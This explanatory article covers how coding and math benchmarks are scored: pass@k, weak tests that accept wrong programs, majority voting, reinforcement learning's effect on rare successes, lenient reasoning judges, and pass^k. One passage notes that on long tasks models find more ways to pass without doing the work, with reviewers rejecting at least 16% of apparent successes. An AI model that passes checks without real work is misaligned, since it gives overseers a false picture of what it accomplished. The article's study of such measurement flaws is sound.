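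| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

These rates are hard to compare because the sample counts differ. HumanEval had the fewest samples and would probably have shown more false positives with a million. The 4% for the final version of CodeContests is more impressive than it looks because it came from more samples, but it is based on only two programs out of 50, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

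To create more tests, Li and colleagues made small random changes to existing inputs, such as raising a number by one or swapping two letters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests, so the added tests explain only part of the fall from 62% to 4%.

Many of the remaining programs gave correct answers but were too slow. Codeforces does not display the full text of long tests, so the dataset probably lacks many of the large inputs that expose slow programs. AlphaCode's solve rates on CodeContests are therefore probably too high by a contest's standards. Its contest rankings are unaffected because Codeforces itself judged those submissions.

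In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues measured how much weak tests had inflated HumanEval scores. ChatGPT wrote about 30 new inputs for each problem, and a program altered them to produce more, for an average of 764 tests per problem. The original tests had accepted one wrong program that was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order.

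Across 26 models, scores fell by as much as 19.3% at pass@1 and 28.9% at pass@100, relative to the original scores. These maximums suggest that the problem gets worse with more samples, but individual models tell a more complicated story:

| Model | pass@1 | Relative fall | pass@100 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 69.4% → 62.5% | 10% | 94.0% → 91.1% | 3% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 52.0% → 43.1% | 17% | 95.0% → 89.4% | 6% |
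| Vicuna-7B | 10.9% → 10.3% | 6% | 42.3% → 35.0% | 17% |
| StableLM-7B | 2.7% → 2.6% | 4% | 15.8% → 11.9% | 25% |

In 100 tries, a strong model has usually written a correct program as well as the wrong one that passed the original tests, so the problem stays solved when better tests reject the wrong one. A weak model may have written only the wrong one. There are exceptions, as some weak models lost less at 100 samples than at one, but the pattern means that false positives can't explain most of a strong model's gain from repeated sampling. Nor does the 30% of wrong programs that Li and colleagues found on HumanEval mean that 30% fewer problems were solved.

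Better tests also changed some rankings. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did not beat ChatGPT on the original HumanEval but did on the extended version. Giving every model the same tests therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, although WizardCoder's lead was only about two problems out of 164.

Bad tests can also reject correct programs. Liu and colleagues found errors in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, including one that treated December 31, 1999 as an invalid date. *CodeContests+* (2025), which checked AlphaCode's dataset against real contest submissions, found many faulty test cases that made programs crash or give meaningless output. *CodeAssay* (2026) audited its own benchmark and showed that 59 of its test suites accepted a wrong program and that 28 required behavior the task description never mentioned. Regrading 1,890 programs with the corrected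 tests changed 83 verdicts from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the number of passes rose by only four.

Newer benchmarks have better tests but still produce false positives. The tests in *AetherCode* (2025) accept every correct program and reject every incorrect program that its developers collected. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 6.5% for 101 examples from LiveCodeBench, a widely used set of contest problems. In *OJBench* (2025), the scores of all models, including strong reasoning models, fell as the number of tests grew. Long tasks give a model more ways to pass without doing the work. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR tasks longer than eight hours.

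## Choosing an answer without the test suite, and telling skill from luck

To use one of 100 generated programs, a person has to know which one works. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that pass@k assumes an oracle makes this choice. No oracle is available when, for example, a programmer types a description into an autocomplete tool, wants one suggestion, and has no tests to check it.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the oracle contributes, using Codex-S, a version of Codex that they trained further on correct standalone functions. These are its results on HumanEval:

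| How the program is chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A single sample | 37.7% |
| The sample with the highest mean log-probability, out of 100 | 44.5% |
| Any sample that passes the tests, out of 100 (oracle) | 77.5% |

A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so the mean over a program measures the model's average confidence per token. Choosing the program with the highest sum of log-probabilities instead can do slightly worse than picking at random, probably because every extra token lowers the sum. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each add up to −6.9, while 40 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each add up to −8.9, so the sum favors the shorter program even though its tokens were less probable.

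Choosing by mean log-probability closes about a sixth of the gap between a single sample and the oracle. That fraction slightly understates the method, because the single-sample pass rate of 37.7% apparently comes from a temperature of 0. At 0.8, which gives the variety that selection needs, a random sample from Codex-S passed only 32.2% of the time. The method closes about a quarter of the gap from that lower baseline.

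When a problem includes example tests, filtering answers by them works far better. This closed 89% of the gap between Codex's pass@1 and pass@1000 on the introductory APPS problems and 70% on the interview problems, although the weak hidden tests in APPS probably make the filter look more effective than it is.

AlphaCode's results show a larger remaining gap. When Li and colleagues chose ten submissions at random, drawing more samples did not help, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no better on average than ten picked from a smaller set. Filtering made the solve rate rise with the number of samples, and clustering raised it further, but both rates stayed well below pass@k.

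### Majority voting

Mathematics questions usually come without example tests, so a common alternative is to sample k solutions and submit the most frequent final answer. The share of problems solved this way is called maj@k.

An early version appears in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. The team trained a second model, called a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct, then took a vote among only the solutions it ranked highest. Voting worked best among the top three to five solutions when they drew 100 samples, and among about the top 30 when they drew 3,200. When they instead submitted only the top-ranked solution, accuracy fell once they drew more than 400 samples, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly rated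 highly. The paper uses its own name, test@N, for the share of problems solved at least once in N guesses, although several of the team had worked on the Codex paper.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) dropped the verifier and counted every vote equally. With 40 samples per problem, this raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the solution's length-adjusted probability gave almost the same result (74.1%), because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. This may help explain why log-probability was a weak guide for Codex-S.

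The notation apparently comes from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), in which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues describe Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained on mathematical and scientific text. They write "maj1@k" when only the most common answer counts and "majn@k" when the n most common answers count. They credit the method to Wang and colleagues and the notation to Li and colleagues, whose n@k it extends.

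Lewkowycz and colleagues also compared voting with pass@k. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva solved 27.6% of problems with one attempt, 43.4% by voting among 256 samples, and 84.5% by pass@256. Some of the correct answers counted by pass@256 came from faulty reasoning, but they estimated that the score would still exceed 68% without them. Voting reached 97% of its final accuracy with 64 samples, while pass@k kept rising. More samples help voting only by making it clearer which answer the model gives most often, and after a while there is little doubt left. Pass@k can keep rising because it also counts correct answers that the model gives very rarely.

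Voting requires recognizing when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers, though Lewkowycz and colleagues still needed algebra software to match 1/√3 with √3/3. It is harder for programs, because two correct programs almost never have the same text, and no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike. AlphaCode clusters programs by their outputs and submits from the largest cluster first, which is in effect a majority vote on behavior, except that it submits ten programs instead of one.

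### When the most common answer is wrong

The right answer wins a vote if it is more common than each wrong answer, even without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a model with a 30% chance of being right can still win if its errors are scattered. Suppose two models each give the correct answer with probability 0.3. One spreads its errors over seven wrong answers, with probability 0.1 each. The other gives one wrong answer with probability 0.5 and various others with a combined probability of 0.2.

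| | Scattered errors | One common error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 30% | 30% |
| Vote among 100 samples | over 99% | about 1% |
| Vote as k grows without limit | 100% | 0% |
| Pass@10 | 97% | 97% |

Pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ in both cases, so it is the same whether a model's right answer is easy to find or outvoted. The example also contradicts the survey's statement that voting only becomes more accurate with more samples. For the model with one common error, adding samples makes the wrong result more likely.

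*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports results consistent with this on GSM8K and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. When most samples were correct, voting chose a correct answer at least 99% of the time on both. When correct samples were in the minority, voting succeeded on 19.3% of the GSM8K problems, slightly less than the 21.7% from picking at random. On Countdown it succeeded on 38.8%, twice the random rate, presumably because a correct answer was often the most common one even without a majority.

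A trained verifier cut the overall selection error on Countdown from 24.7% to 3.1%, but it barely improved on voting for GSM8K. The task, as well as the model, therefore affects how much of pass@k a user can obtain in practice.

### Rare successes before and after training

A rare correct sample might show an ability that training could make reliable, even when nobody can pick that sample out. Developers now often train models by reinforcement learning with automatic checking. The model samples several solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Flexibility Trap* that this method can only reinforce solutions the model already samples sometimes, so a high pass@k shows that there are correct solutions to reinforce.

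Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model do anything the original, or base, model could not. They used pass@k instead of voting because voting can discard a correct answer that the model produced. The trained models did better at k = 1, but with tens or hundreds of samples the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128.

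For example, suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0. Average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45, but pass@128 falls from 0.96 to 0.50. Cobbe and colleagues had seen something similar in 2021 without reinforcement learning. As they trained a model longer on the same problems, its score with one guess kept improving while its score with 100 guesses fell.

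Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it already had, but often reduces the number it can find. This supports the view that a base model's rare successes are useful. It also makes pass@k an awkward measure of ability, because the trained models, which most users would prefer, score lower on it.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers an explanation for the loss. If training could take every possible solution into account, it would make even very rare correct ones more common. A solution with initial probability w would end up with probability

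w e^β / (w e^β + 1 − w),

where β is the strength of the reward. With w = 0.01 and β = 5, that is 0.60. In practice, training sees only a small group of samples at a time. With eight samples and w = 0.01, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the model learns almost nothing about that problem. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes its output less varied, and the rare solution can disappear before training has reinforced it.

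Zhou tested a simple remedy on a model with seven billion parameters. If the base model failed all eight attempts at a problem, Zhou used that problem only to keep the new model close to the base model during training. Across three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and the score at large k compared with ordinary training. The shrinkage that Yue and colleagues found therefore seems to be at least partly caused by the training method. But Zhou checked only the final answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the additional correct answers were well reasoned.

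Training may also extend what a model can do when the task requires a sequence of actions. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) varied the number of attempts, k, and the number of searches allowed in each attempt, T. To find the nationality of a film's director, a model must look up who directed the film and then search for that person. If it gets only one search per attempt, repeating the attempt does not help.

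Given 64 attempts per question, with up to five searches in each, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved. If each of these six changes were a coin flip, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the trained model gained three and lost three, so changes of this size can easily be noise. Failing all 64 attempts also doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 about half the time.

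The comparison with imitation is stronger evidence. A model that Zhai and colleagues trained to copy worked examples for the same 200 training problems solved only 73 of the questions. The reinforcement-trained model solved all but one of those 73, plus nine others. Zhai and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning expands ability is plausible for these tasks, but the comparison with the base model is weak evidence for it.

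### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach a correct answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would give a pass@1024 of 64%. Because Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 samples, they read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes to check for lucky guesses.

They looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for four of six. Lewkowycz and colleagues applied a stricter test to Minerva, looking only at cases where the vote failed and just one sample had the right answer. They estimated that 30% of these answers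 came from faulty reasoning. Luck thus explains a substantial minority of rare successes in mathematics, but most of those in these small samples rested on valid reasoning.

Yue and colleagues thought that code largely avoids the problem of lucky guesses, because guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. This is too optimistic when the tests are weak, as the false positives on HumanEval and APPS show.

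Because reading thousands of solutions by hand is impractical, Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@k, named after the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out. A sample counts only if its answer is right and a second language model, acting as judge, approves the reasoning. Finding that much of the base models' lead at large k was luck would answer Yue and colleagues, but only if the judge notices bad reasoning.

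Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by damaging 720 correct solutions in controlled ways. In one version, they changed a number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer alone:

| Judge | Approved undamaged | Approved with a wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6 | 98% | 98% |
| R1-distill (the metric's original judge) | 90% | 92% |

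Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. When the final answer was wrong, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected far more solutions, but they rejected fewer if the reasoning contained the same wrong answer. The original judge approved most wrong answers too. The judges evidently checked mainly whether the reasoning matched the answer, not whether each step was valid.

A judge might reasonably forgive one changed number, and a real lucky guess may contain worse errors that a judge would catch. On older models, CoT-Pass@k averaged 19.7 points below pass@k, so the judges did reject many answers. On current models the difference was only 4.1 points. That could mean newer models rarely guess, but the judges are too lenient to establish this. For now, the small hand checks are better evidence about luck than the automated metric.

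### Succeeding every time

For many uses, a system that succeeds once in eight attempts is not good enough, even if its success reflects skill. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, rather than at least one, as in pass@k. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass^k is p^k. With p = 0.9, pass@8 is almost exactly 100% and pass^8 is 43%.

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, report both pass@8 and pass^8. They ran nine models eight times on each of 160 accounting tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. They treat pass@8 as a ceiling on what a model can do and pass^8 as a floor for its consistency. Muse-Spark-1.1 had the highest pass@8, at 21.5%, and GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest pass^8, at 2.6%. The best model therefore depends on whether a user needs one success in eight runs or success in all eight.

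A grader that accepts wrong results inflates pass@k, which needs only one accepted result. Wrongly rejecting correct results lowers pass^k, because every run has to pass. In APEX-Accounting, a language model judges each result against a list of typically about ten criteria, and a result passes only if it meets them all. In a check against human experts, the judge wrongly rejected 2.6% of the criteria that a result had met. If those errors were independent, a flawless model would pass all eight runs of a ten-criterion task only about one time in eight. The judge probably repeats the same mistakes on the same task, which would make the effect smaller, but the lowest failure rate a flawless model could get is still likely somewhat higher than 2.6%.
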